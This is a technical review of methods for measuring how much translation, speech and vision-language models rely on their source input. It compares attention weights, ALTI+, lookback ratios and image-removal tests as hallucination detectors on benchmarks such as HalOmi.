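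So comparing norms with $S/(S+t-1)$ could give the wrong direction for the shift. The $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule is also rough, because real attention is not even. A safer baseline for norms is to keep the trained model's value vectors, replace its attention weights with equal ones and recompute both outputs.

### Word alignment is the wrong test

Researchers often check attribution methods against word alignments made by people. The method links each output word to the source word with the highest score. If $A$ is the set of these links, $M$ the links that annotators marked as certain and $P$ the links they accept as possible (including the certain ones), the alignment error rate is

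$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap M| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |M|} .$$

If annotators marked 5 links as certain, and a method proposes 6 links, of which 4 are certain and 5 are at least possible, the error rate is $1 - 9/11$, or 18%.

Ferrando and colleagues calculated this for 508 German-English sentence pairs, using the fifth layer of their six-layer model. They trained the model five times from different random starting points.

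| Score used for the links | Alignment error rate | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 1.7 |
| Norms of the weighted vectors | 41.4% | 1.4 |
| Norms, with the residual connection and normalisation | 42.5% | 0.8 |
| ALTI+ contributions | 38.8% | 1.3 |

ALTI+ has the lowest alignment error, but that error depends only on which source word gets the highest score, so it doesn't measure the balance between source and prefix. Suppose that at "dogs" a method assigns 50% to "Hunden", 20% to "Angst" and 10% to the other German words together, for a source share of 80%. Dividing all these scores by ten would reduce the source share to 8%, but "Hunden" would still have the highest score, so the alignment error would be the same.

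Adding the residual connection and normalisation to the norm-based measurement raised the alignment error by about one percentage point, which is within the spread of the training runs. In BERT, the same addition reduced the share attributed to other words from 85% to 19%. The part of the calculation that most affects the balance therefore hardly changes the result of the alignment test.

The test also uses a single layer's cross-attention contributions, so it doesn't check how ALTI+ combines layers. Much of the improvement over attention weights may come from ignoring the end-of-sentence token. In the 2021 study by Ferrando and Costa-jussà, leaving out the weights on the final tokens by itself reduced the error to 39.3%.

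A method can also disagree with human alignments and still be right about the model. If the decoder uses the German noun to choose between "a" and "the", a method that shows this is correct but scores badly against human alignments. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge this tension and say that human-like alignments do not imply faithful explanations, or vice versa.

### Hallucinations made on purpose

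A better outside test is to check whether the source share is low when the output is detached from the source. Ferrando and colleagues found a low source share in hallucinations they induced by putting an unknown-word token in the prefix. They counted a result as a hallucination if the original translation scored at least 20 BLEU and the one produced with the token scored at most 3.

The result is encouraging, but the inserted token alone could have caused the drop in source share. The test lacks a comparison with sentences that the model translated well despite the same token. If their source share fell as much, the measure would be responding to the strange prefix rather than the hallucination. A BLEU score below 3 also doesn't prove that the text is unrelated to the source, since a poor translation in different words can score just as low.

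Dale and colleagues induced hallucinations in HalOmi more directly, by multiplying every cross-attention output by 0.3. This is another known-answer test, because it reduces the source's contribution and should therefore lower a measured source share. If the self-attention output has norm 4 and the cross-attention output has norm 1, the source share by norm falls from 20% to 7%. Of the several methods they scored on these translations, ALTI+ did best, with 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average log-probability of the output tokens, a much simpler signal, scored 0.72.

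On the model's natural hallucinations, the order was reversed, with ALTI+ scoring 0.74 and log-probability 0.79. The result held when the two sets were matched for type of error, text and languages. The order probably reversed because scaling cross-attention changes the quantity ALTI+ measures, whereas natural hallucinations may arise in some other way. Passing the artificial test shows that the measure responds to the source, but not that hallucinations usually begin with a low source share.

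### Natural hallucinations in German-English

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, ran the first test of this idea on natural hallucinations. They used the 3,415 annotated translations from Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, and the model that had produced them. For each translation, they averaged the ALTI+ source share over the output tokens. They chose ALTI+ over LRP because LRP takes more computation.

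The table reports AUC and precision. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that is not one, so guessing would give 50%. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. "Fully detached" hallucinations have nothing to do with the source.

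| Detector | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all hallucinations | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ source share | 84.9 | 12.5 | 98.7 | 67.4 |
| Average log-probability | 83.0 | 13.9 | 93.5 | 31.0 |
| COMET-QE (predicts quality) | 70.2 | 14.2 | 66.1 | 6.0 |
| LASER (compares meanings) | 79.4 | 14.4 | 91.2 | 20.8 |
| LaBSE (compares meanings) | 91.7 | 25.9 | 98.5 | 70.3 |
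| XNLI (tests whether each sentence implies the other) | 90.9 | 24.1 | 98.7 | 60.4 |

The source share detects fully detached output with more than twice the precision of log-probability. Its precision is also close to that of LaBSE, which needs a separate model trained on many languages. This is good evidence that ALTI+ reflects actual reliance on the source.

ALTI+ does much worse when all hallucinations are counted. Dale and colleagues count 323 hallucinations among the 3,415 translations, or 9.5% (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins reported 294). To catch 90% of them, ALTI+ would have to flag about 2,300 translations, of which only 12.5% would be hallucinations, barely more than in the collection as a whole. Precision would be even lower in ordinary use, because this collection consists mostly of translations that some detector had already marked as suspicious.

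Averaging over tokens probably explains much of the difference. Suppose a translation has 20 tokens, of which 15 are normal with a source share of 65% and 5 are invented with a share of 30%. The average is 56%, which a correct but predictable sentence could also have. A fully invented translation would average 30%. Dale and colleagues found two peaks in the scores for partial hallucinations, one near the scores for full hallucinations and the other near those for ordinary translation errors. Taking the lowest average over any five consecutive tokens might catch more of those near the second peak.

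They also used the source share to repair translations. For each suspicious translation, they generated ten alternatives with dropout left on, which randomly switches off parts of the model, and kept the one with the highest share. Human annotators judged 200 sentences chosen to resemble the output of a good detector. Choosing by ALTI+ raised the proportion of correct translations from 20% to 49%, with about the same hallucination rate as choosing by COMET-QE. Any new attempt at a badly translated sentence would produce some of this gain, so the natural comparison is an alternative picked at random.

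### Eighteen language directions

The German-English results don't carry over fully to other languages. HalOmi has 144 to 197 translations in each of 18 directions, all produced by a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. Translators marked each one as having no hallucination, one or two invented words, a partial hallucination or a full one. A detector's score is the percentage of pairs with different labels that it ranks in the right order.

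*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the results by language and adds a new detector, which matches words between the two sentences and looks for output words that have no match.

| Detector | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Spanish-Yoruba, both ways | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ source share | 78 | 71 | 66 | 75 |
| Average log-probability | 88 | 70 | 60 | 79 |
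| Unusual attention patterns | 53 | 56 | 49 | 53 |
| LaBSE | 89 | 66 | 61 | 78 |
| BLASER-QE (trained on human quality ratings) | 89 | 79 | 63 | 83 |
| OTTAWA | 91 | 67 | 59 | 79 |

ALTI+ scores varied widely around their average, with 97 for English to German but 36 for English to Russian. The Russian score means that hallucinations in that direction tended to have a higher source share than the other translations. Results for a single direction are unreliable because as few as 3% of its translations may be hallucinations, or about five in a direction with 150 sentences. Still, the Russian result suggests that a threshold chosen for one language pair may not work for another.

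Attention patterns were almost useless for finding hallucinations. In most heads, about 75% of the attention weight went to the end-of-sentence token, and leaving that token out didn't help much. Measuring contributions instead of weights clearly helps.

The source share scored 0.48 for omissions, where the translation leaves out part of the source. This is a good sign, because if the decoder skips half a sentence and translates the other half well, every word it writes still has support in the source. Dale and colleagues detected omissions by instead measuring how much the decoder used each source token, which scored 0.77.

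A detector can work well without measuring reliance on the source. LaBSE and OTTAWA only compare the source text with its translation, without using the translation model's internals, and they still score higher than ALTI+ on average. So although detection scores are useful for checking a measure of reliance, a measure with a lower score isn't necessarily a worse account of what the decoder did.

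### False alarms and misses

HalOmi includes some English-Spanish examples that show why no threshold would work perfectly.

| English | Spanish output | ALTI+ source share | Translators' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | 0.23 | Hallucination |
| ":::Oh" | "¿Por qué no lo haces?" (Why don't you do it?) | 0.37 | Hallucination |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | 0.58 | Correct |
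| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | 0.58 | "Amigo" is invented |
| A sentence about Larry Grayson and Wikipedia | A full translation | 0.64 | Correct |
| "Speaker of the House" | Adds "de Representantes" (of Representatives) | 0.64 | The addition is invented |

The two severe hallucinations are easy to find, but in the other four rows, a correct translation and a slightly invented one have the same score. "Amigo" is one word among several, so it hardly affects the average. "De Representantes" reasonably completes "House", and the decoder may well have used the English word to write it. In that case, the source share correctly measures the model's reliance on its input, and the disagreement is about what counts as a hallucination.

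Several detectors wrongly flag "Jeez", probably because it is slang with many possible translations. Very short inputs were also unusual in the model's training data.

Length could also affect the results because the output is much longer than the source in both severe cases. Under the equal-contribution baseline, the source's share averages 71% over the translation with 20 tokens on each side, but 42% with 5 source tokens and 20 output tokens. To the extent that a measured source share follows the token count, it will flag long outputs from short inputs regardless of what the decoder did. Comparing it with a detector that uses only the length ratio would show how much this matters.

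For single words, ALTI+ did better than log-probability, with an average score of 78 against 70 in Huang and colleagues' table. This fits the idea that averaging weakens ALTI+ for whole sentences. But scoring single words can also produce false alarms. HalOmi gives a split word the worst score among its pieces, and the last piece usually has a low source share, so a long but correct word can look invented. Log-probability instead tends to be low at the beginnings of words and sentences. Combining the two measures improved the results.

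Token contributions also contain information that the total share leaves out. Xu and colleagues found a slightly higher source share in hallucinations, but still built a hallucination detector from token contributions. It did better than quality estimators and large pretrained models on English-Chinese and German-English data.

### Attention as a sign of grounding in speech

Attention weights have been more useful in speech recognition, where words come in the same order as the sounds. *NPUsper* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this to run Whisper live on phones. Whisper is designed for 30 seconds of audio and often outputs words that nobody said when given less, so live systems usually pad the recording. To avoid padding, *NPUsper* checks each token as the decoder writes it.

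The system averages the cross-attention weights of the last decoder layer over its heads and subtracts the previous content token's weights. After some smoothing, it finds the audio frame where attention rose most, $f^+$, and the frame where attention fell most, $f^-$. If $f^+ < f^-$, attention has jumped backwards in the recording, so the system treats the token as a hallucination and stops.

Of 250 recordings without padding, 34.4% produced hallucinations. The backward-jump rule reduced this to 4.4%, and the full version to 0%. A rule that always stopped early would also reach 0%, so undesired detections matter just as much. Their rate was 75.7% for the simple rule. Smoothing reduced it to 67.4%, skipping punctuation to 19.2%, and also skipping pieces of split words to 9.9%. The prefix largely determines punctuation and pieces of split words, so the decoder has no particular place in the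 recording to attend to when producing them.

The same settings reduced hallucinations in larger versions of Whisper, from 24.0% to 2.0% for the small model and from 36.4% to 6.8% for the medium one. This is good evidence that backward jumps accompany invented text in Whisper.

The rule depends on where attention moves, not on the size of the cross-attention output, so it doesn't measure how much the decoder relies on the audio. A decoder could move forward through the recording while taking its words mostly from the prefix. The rule also wouldn't suit translation, where the decoder may have to go back to an earlier source word to produce a correct output.

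### Judging attributions by what a student learns

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, tested attribution methods using a teacher and a student model. They used each method to compute how much each source token mattered for each output token in the teacher, a trained translation model. They then added these scores to the attention of the student, a smaller, untrained model, multiplied or averaged the two, or replaced the attention with the scores. A method counts as better if its scores help the student produce the right translation.

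They did this for translation from German, French and Arabic into English, with two teachers. Attention weights, Value Zeroing and a gradient method applied to a layer's activations gave the largest gains in BLEU. Integrated gradients, gradient times input and several other gradient methods gave smaller and less consistent gains.

Attention weights therefore do very well here, although they had the highest alignment error of the four scores that Ferrando and colleagues compared and were close to chance in HalOmi. The results differ because this test depends on how easily a student can use the scores, and attention scores already have the form that an attention module uses. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found evidence for this when they trained another model to reproduce each method's scores. The methods whose highest scores it reproduced best also helped the student most. A faithful score would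 do badly in this test if it were hard to imitate.

The student also receives scores computed using the whole target translation, including words it hasn't generated yet, so the scores may contain hints about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues intend this as an idealised comparison, not a measure of normal translation quality. Like word alignment, the test mainly concerns which source words matter for which output words, so a method could rank first and still measure the balance between source and prefix very inaccurately.

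### What to report

Anyone publishing a source share should give enough detail for others to repeat it and to see which choices it depends on:

- The exact formula, including what any "average difference" is an average of.
- The layers it covers and the rule for combining them, with a separate value for each layer if possible.
- Whether it includes the residual connection and layer normalisation, and whether the model normalises before or after each module.
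- The number of training runs and the spread between them. Results for more than one vector size also help, since the shift in the sign language study depended on it.
- The source and output lengths, with a suitable baseline next to any curve over $t$. For measures that add up token contributions, that is $S/(S+t-1)$.
- Whether the start token counts as prefix, is left out, or has its own column. Language tags need the same treatment.
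- Whether the sample includes wrong outputs. If it does, separate results for correct and wrong ones are more useful than one average.
- At least one intervention on the same sentences, such as replacing the source or patching cross-attention as in the Whisper experiments. The report should name the replacement and give the change in the word's probability alongside the source share, especially where the two disagree.

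## Measuring models that have no cross-attention

Many current systems that describe images, answer questions about documents or translate text have no cross-attention. In these decoder-only models, the image, recording or document becomes a run of tokens in the same sequence as the generated text, and one self-attention module reads them all. The sequence usually contains an instruction too, such as "Describe the image". If the image takes up $L_v$ positions and the instruction $L$, the sequence at decoding step $t$ has

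$$n_t = L_v + L + t - 1$$

positions, in the notation of *Dual-Latent Memory Routing for Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026). In this section, "input" means everything before the first generated token, so it covers both the source and the instruction.

There are no longer two module outputs to compare. One can still divide the self-attention output by token group, which gives, leaving out the heads and the output bias,

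$$s_t = \underbrace{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{input}} \alpha_{t,i}\, f(h_i)}_{\text{from the input}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{generated}} \alpha_{t,j}\, f(h_j)}_{\text{from the generated text}} .$$

Input tokens and generated tokens share one softmax, so the weights on the input have no fixed total, unlike cross-attention weights. Their total can fall during generation, and some of the fall is automatic because each new token adds a positive term to the softmax denominator, which lowers the weights on all the others. *Look on Demand* (2026) describes this as attention dilution. If 600 image tokens and all the generated tokens had equal scores, the image would get 97% of the attention after 20 generated tokens and 67% after 300.

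Information also mixes between the groups. Instruction tokens that come after the image can attend to it, so their states already contain information about the image when the model starts its answer. Attention to the instruction may therefore bring in image information indirectly.

### Totals and averages

Suppose 600 input tokens receive 0.6 of the attention and 20 generated tokens receive 0.4. The input's share of the total attention is 60%. But each input token receives 0.001 on average and each generated token receives 0.02, so the input's share calculated from these averages is $0.001/0.021$, or about 5%.

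Comparing the norms of the two group vectors gives yet another result. If all the value vectors have norm 1, point in unrelated directions, and are weighted equally within each group, the input vector has a norm of about $0.6/\sqrt{600} = 0.024$ and the generated vector has a norm of about $0.4/\sqrt{20} = 0.089$.

| Measure | Input share in the example | Input share if every token got equal attention |
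|---|---|---|
| Total weight | 60% | 97% |
| Average weight per token | 5% | 50% |
| Norm of the group vector | 22% | 85% |

By all three measures, the generated tokens get a far larger share than they would under equal attention (last column), so the three shares are not contradictory.

The choice between totals and averages also affects the trend over time. If the input's total share of attention stays at 60% while the generated text grows from 20 to 200 tokens, its share by per-token average rises from 5% to 33%. A plot of averages would then seem to show attention shifting toward the input, although the division of attention between the input and the generated text hadn't changed.

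### The lookback ratio

The best-known measure of this kind uses averages. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, defined the lookback ratio for each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ as

$$\mathrm{LR}_t^{\ell,h} = \frac{A_t^{\ell,h}(\text{input})}{A_t^{\ell,h}(\text{input}) + A_t^{\ell,h}(\text{generated})},$$

where $A$ is the average weight per token in a group. Before the first generated token, the second group is empty. *LEMON* (2026) sets its average to 0, and *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) gets the same result by never dividing by less than 1. The ratio at that step is therefore always 1, whatever the model does.

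Chuang and colleagues used the lookback ratio to detect contextual hallucinations, where the model writes something its input doesn't support even though the input contains the correct facts. They had Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from supplied documents. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages, and its judgments agreed with human ones 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries. The detector averages each of the model's 1,024 ratios over a passage and feeds the averages to a logistic regression.

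The table shows AUC (50 is chance) when the researchers trained a detector on one task and tested it on the other.

| Detector | Questions to summaries, marked passages | Summaries to questions, marked passages | Questions to summaries, 8-token windows | Summaries to questions, 8-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.1 | 66.0 |
| Hidden states of layer 28 | 83.6 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
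| Existing text-entailment model | 76.6 | 58.6 | 57.1 | 61.8 |

On passages whose boundaries are known, the ratios do about as well as the hidden states, which contain far more information. On short windows, the ratios do clearly better, though their score of 66 is still weak. The detector also worked on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, after a linear regression matched the two models' heads. Its AUC for questions was 80.6, compared with 93.3 for a detector trained on the larger model.

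The researchers then used the detector to choose among eight candidate continuations at a time. The proportion of faithful summaries on another news dataset rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Choosing with the layer-28 detector left it at 48.9%, so the gain didn't come just from having more candidates.

The lookback ratio is still not a source share, because in some heads more attention to the input went with correct text, and in others more attention to the generated text did. Detectors that used only the 100 heads with the most positive weights, or only the 100 with the most negative, scored about 73 to 75, while one that used the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign scored 81 to 83. Chuang and colleagues suspect that some heads keep the output consistent with itself and so should attend to the generated text. Averaging the ratios across all heads would mix heads with different roles.

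The ratio also depends on what the input group includes. The original ratio counts the instruction and the question as context. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (2026) instead computes a ratio for each retrieved piece of text, which comes closer to measuring reliance on the source.

### Attention that isn't use

Attention sinks cause the same problem here as in translation models, and the norms of the weighted value vectors would again help identify the sinks that add little. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sink in the prompt can attract attention without ensuring that the model uses the rest of the context. In vision-language models, which read images and write text, *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026) found image tokens that attracted attention step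 after step, regardless of the text.

A less obvious problem is that the results can depend on position in the output. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) measured attention to the image in about 5,000 captions by LLaVA-1.5. Averaged over all positions, the model attended more to the image when naming objects that were in the picture than when naming invented ones, as earlier studies had reported. But at most individual positions, it attended to the image as much or more when naming invented objects.

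Both results are correct, because image attention falls as the caption gets longer and invented objects tend to come late. Suppose real objects get 0.30 early in the caption and 0.10 late, while invented ones get 0.32 and 0.12. If 80% of the real objects and 20% of the invented ones come early, the average is 0.26 for real objects and 0.16 for invented ones. Real objects get more attention on average even though they get less at both positions, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

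Repetition has a similar effect. The first mention of an object gets more image attention than later ones, and the model repeats real objects more often. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the gap between real and hallucinated objects largely disappeared. A study that links low image attention to hallucination without controlling for position may therefore have measured mainly the position of the words in the text.

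### Taking the image away

Removing the image tests its effect directly. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, ran the model twice at each step with the same text, once with the image and once without it, and compared the distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token. Their main measure was the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

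$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_w \left(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{q_w}\right)^2} .$$

Suppose "dog" and "cat" are the only possible tokens, and the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 with the image. If it gives "dog" 0.3 without the image, the distance is 0.46. If it gives "dog" 0.8, the distance is 0.10. A second measure is the rank, without the image, of the token that is most probable with the image. Here that token is "dog", and its rank is 2 when its probability without the image is 0.3 and 1 when it is 0.8.

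In 5,000 captions by an earlier version of LLaVA, the average distance fell as the text got longer. Favero and colleagues fitted an exponential decay with a rate of 0.016 per token, which halves the distance about every 43 tokens. After about 30 tokens the average rank was close to 1, so the model would usually have chosen the same token without the image. Mentions of objects that were not in the image also became more frequent as the captions got longer.

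Like other measures with a fixed prefix, the rank leaves out what the image contributed through the earlier words, so it does not show that the later text ignored the picture. Once a caption mentions a chef, "kitchen" is easy to guess without the image. Favero and colleagues recognise that the fall needn't be a problem if the caption already contains the relevant information. The objection about position also applies to the link with hallucination, since both quantities change as the caption gets longer.

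Their attempt to raise the dependence is stronger evidence. They increased the scores of tokens that the image made more likely, with larger increases later in the caption. With a moderate correction, the proportion of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture fell from 8.0% to 5.8%. But more dependence on the image isn't always better. A correction five times as strong kept the dependence higher, but the proportion was 7.2%, and the captions covered only 45.5% of the objects present, down from 53.5% without any correction. One caption left out a man walking a dog, probably because the text alone made him easy to predict.

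*CRoPS* (2026) extends the measure and also reports that dependence on the image falls drastically during generation. Because a distance can't show whether the image made the chosen token more or less likely, *Reducing Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Emphasizing Image-negative Tokens* (2026) uses a signed score from −1 to 1 and replaces the image with a noisy one. Tokens scoring above 0.25 depend on the image, and tokens scoring below −0.25 are more likely with the noisy image than with the real one.

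### When the model still needs to look

Deleting the image also removes its information from the states the model computes for the instruction. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) intervened more narrowly, blocking attention from chosen tokens to the image while keeping all the states the model had already computed. They then measured how far accuracy fell. Their main model was Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters, and the tasks included counting coloured objects.

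When the model answered at once, blocking the answer tokens' access to the image caused no observable loss, but blocking the question tokens' access in the earlier layers caused one. The relevant image information had apparently already passed into the question tokens. When the model reasoned step by step, it still used the image during generation. Blocking access after 32 generated tokens reduced accuracy by about two thirds as much as blocking it from the start, and blocking it after 64 tokens caused only a small loss.

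The number of tokens was not the main reason for the decline. When the prompt listed the colour of every object, blocking the image did not hurt performance at any point tested, but it did when the same list left out the colours. The researchers also replaced the stored image states with those of a different picture. This shifted the model's answers towards the count in the other picture, though the effect was smaller once the model had written down the colours it needed.

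*Remember-R1* (2026) tracks the share of attention on image tokens through long chains of reasoning and describes its fall as visual forgetting. That can happen, but the results above suggest that attention may also fall because the model has already written down the relevant facts. Osaka and colleagues note that a fall in attention does not imply that removing access to the image would reduce accuracy less, and that unchanged accuracy after removal does not show that the image is unused.

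The type of output matters in other experiments too. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) removed the image tokens after a chosen layer, which degraded captions more than single-token answers. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) dropped the stored image states partway through generation in four Qwen3-VL models, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and output length mostly stayed about the same. But length is a poor measure of reliance on the image, because a model can write just as much when it is guessing.

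### EAGLE

Comparing a token's probability only with the full image and with no image can miss the image's effect. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* that the probability may rise as parts of the image appear and then fall again. Their method, EAGLE, therefore adds the image back piece by piece.

EAGLE first divides the image into regions, 64 in the main captioning test. It looks for regions that are sufficient for the chosen words and whose removal makes those words less likely. The score for a set of regions $S$ out of all regions $V$ adds the two properties:

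$$F(S) = \sum_{i} p(y_i \mid S) + \sum_i \big(1 - p(y_i \mid V \setminus S)\big),$$

with the instruction and the earlier words held fixed. A greedy search adds the best remaining region each time, which takes 2,080 evaluations for 64 regions. With the regions in this order, the influence of the image on one token is

$$I_t = \sum_{r=1}^{|V|} \Big( p_r - \min_{j \ge 1} p_j \Big),$$

where $p_r$ is the token's probability with the first $r$ regions visible. Chen and colleagues interpret a high score as reliance on the image and a low one as reliance on language already learned or present.

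For example, probabilities of 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 over four regions give a score of 1.1, while a constant 0.9 gives 0. If the probability without any image is also 0.3, a simple comparison would show no effect in the first case.

The formula never includes the token's probability with no image regions, though. If the first region raises a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and the rest change nothing, the score is 0, as if the image were irrelevant. A token that the image makes less likely can also get a high score, since the formula subtracts the lowest value. And because the score is a sum over regions, scores from images with different numbers of regions aren't comparable.

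The table compares EAGLE with the best competing method on image captions. "Insertion" is the average probability of the caption's tokens as image regions are added in ranked order, so higher is better. "Deletion" is the same average as regions are removed in that order, so lower is better. The last column shows how often the highest-ranked point for an object word fell inside that object's box.

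| Model | Insertion, EAGLE / best other | Deletion, EAGLE / best other | Point inside the box, EAGLE / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.597 / 0.530 | 0.455 / 0.517 | 81% / 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.648 / 0.533 | 0.435 / 0.489 | 81% / 58% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.701 / 0.561 | 0.460 / 0.507 | 78% / 67% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 0.767 / 0.627 | 0.465 / 0.573 | 81% / 58% |

EAGLE's search optimises almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure, so the object boxes are the more independent test. All three columns evaluate only the ranking of regions, so they don't show whether $I_t$ gives the right balance between image and text. EAGLE is also slow. It takes about 436 seconds per caption for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compared with 22 and 63 for two gradient-based methods, but it needs much less memory.

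Hallucinations can come from misreading the source as well as neglecting it. When LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a picture of a surfboard, EAGLE traced the mistake to the surfboard, so the model was using the image.

### Tracing contributions in one sequence

ALTI, the layer-by-layer method that ALTI+ extends, needs no cross-attention. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied it to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Tower, which is Llama 2 trained further for translation. The prompt contained five example translations followed by the sentence to translate. They added up the token contributions within each part, then averaged over the generated tokens.

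In Tower, the sentence to translate contributed more than any example throughout the translation. The prefix contributed more as it grew, and the source contributed less near the end, which matches the pattern in encoder-decoder models. The source contributed more when the models translated into English than out of it. Because these contributions are sums over tokens, the increase in the prefix's contribution needs to be compared with the equal-contribution baseline.

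Earlier examples contributed more than later ones. In models without training on translated text, the first example ranked highest in over 95% of cases. ALTI may produce part of this pattern. In a decoder-only model, the first token can attend only to itself, while every later token can attend to the first. If a later token takes 20% of its state from the first token in each of 32 layers, multiplying the shares attributes 99.9% to the first token. Zaranis and colleagues found that a task description at the beginning received little, which suggests that position alone doesn't explain the pattern. However, the description is short, so fewer token contributions are added up in its total. Placing a copy of the test sentence and its translation last also weakened the pattern, so content matters too.

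Low source contribution identified fully detached translations in Tower with an AUC of 97.3 from German to English and 88.7 from English to Russian. In Llama 2, the AUC from English to Russian was 52.3, close to chance. Tower's hallucinations were usually copies of an example translation, while Llama 2's were not. When the prompt contains several texts, a low source contribution may mean that the model relied on another part of its input, which a two-way split between source and prefix would not show.

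Relevance propagation also works on a single sequence. In heatmaps from *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), linking words relied more on earlier words in the same sentence, while content words also drew on distant context. Hallucinated content words, unlike other content words, showed the same pattern as linking words. Averaging over a whole response dilutes this difference because there are so many linking words.

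### Which methods carry over

| Method | What changes without cross-attention |
|---|---|
| Norms of two module outputs | Does not carry over; the nearest equivalent is the norm of each group's summed vector |
| ALTI+ | The cross-attention step disappears, and ALTI runs on the whole sequence |
| Relevance propagation and gradients | The calculation stays the same; the experimenter adds up scores by group |
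| Noise on the embeddings | Carries over unchanged, with noise on one group at a time |
| Removing the source | Carries over, but deleting the tokens and blocking attention to them answer different questions |
| Shapley values | The instruction becomes a third group, so the calculation needs eight scores instead of four |

Even with methods that carry over unchanged, the experimenter must decide how to treat the instruction. The safest choice is to give it its own column, as with the start token and language tags. Deleting image tokens also moves the later text to earlier positions unless the experimenter keeps the original position numbers, and that shift alone could change the prediction. Using a noisy image of the same size avoids the shift but raises the usual doubts about choosing a replacement.
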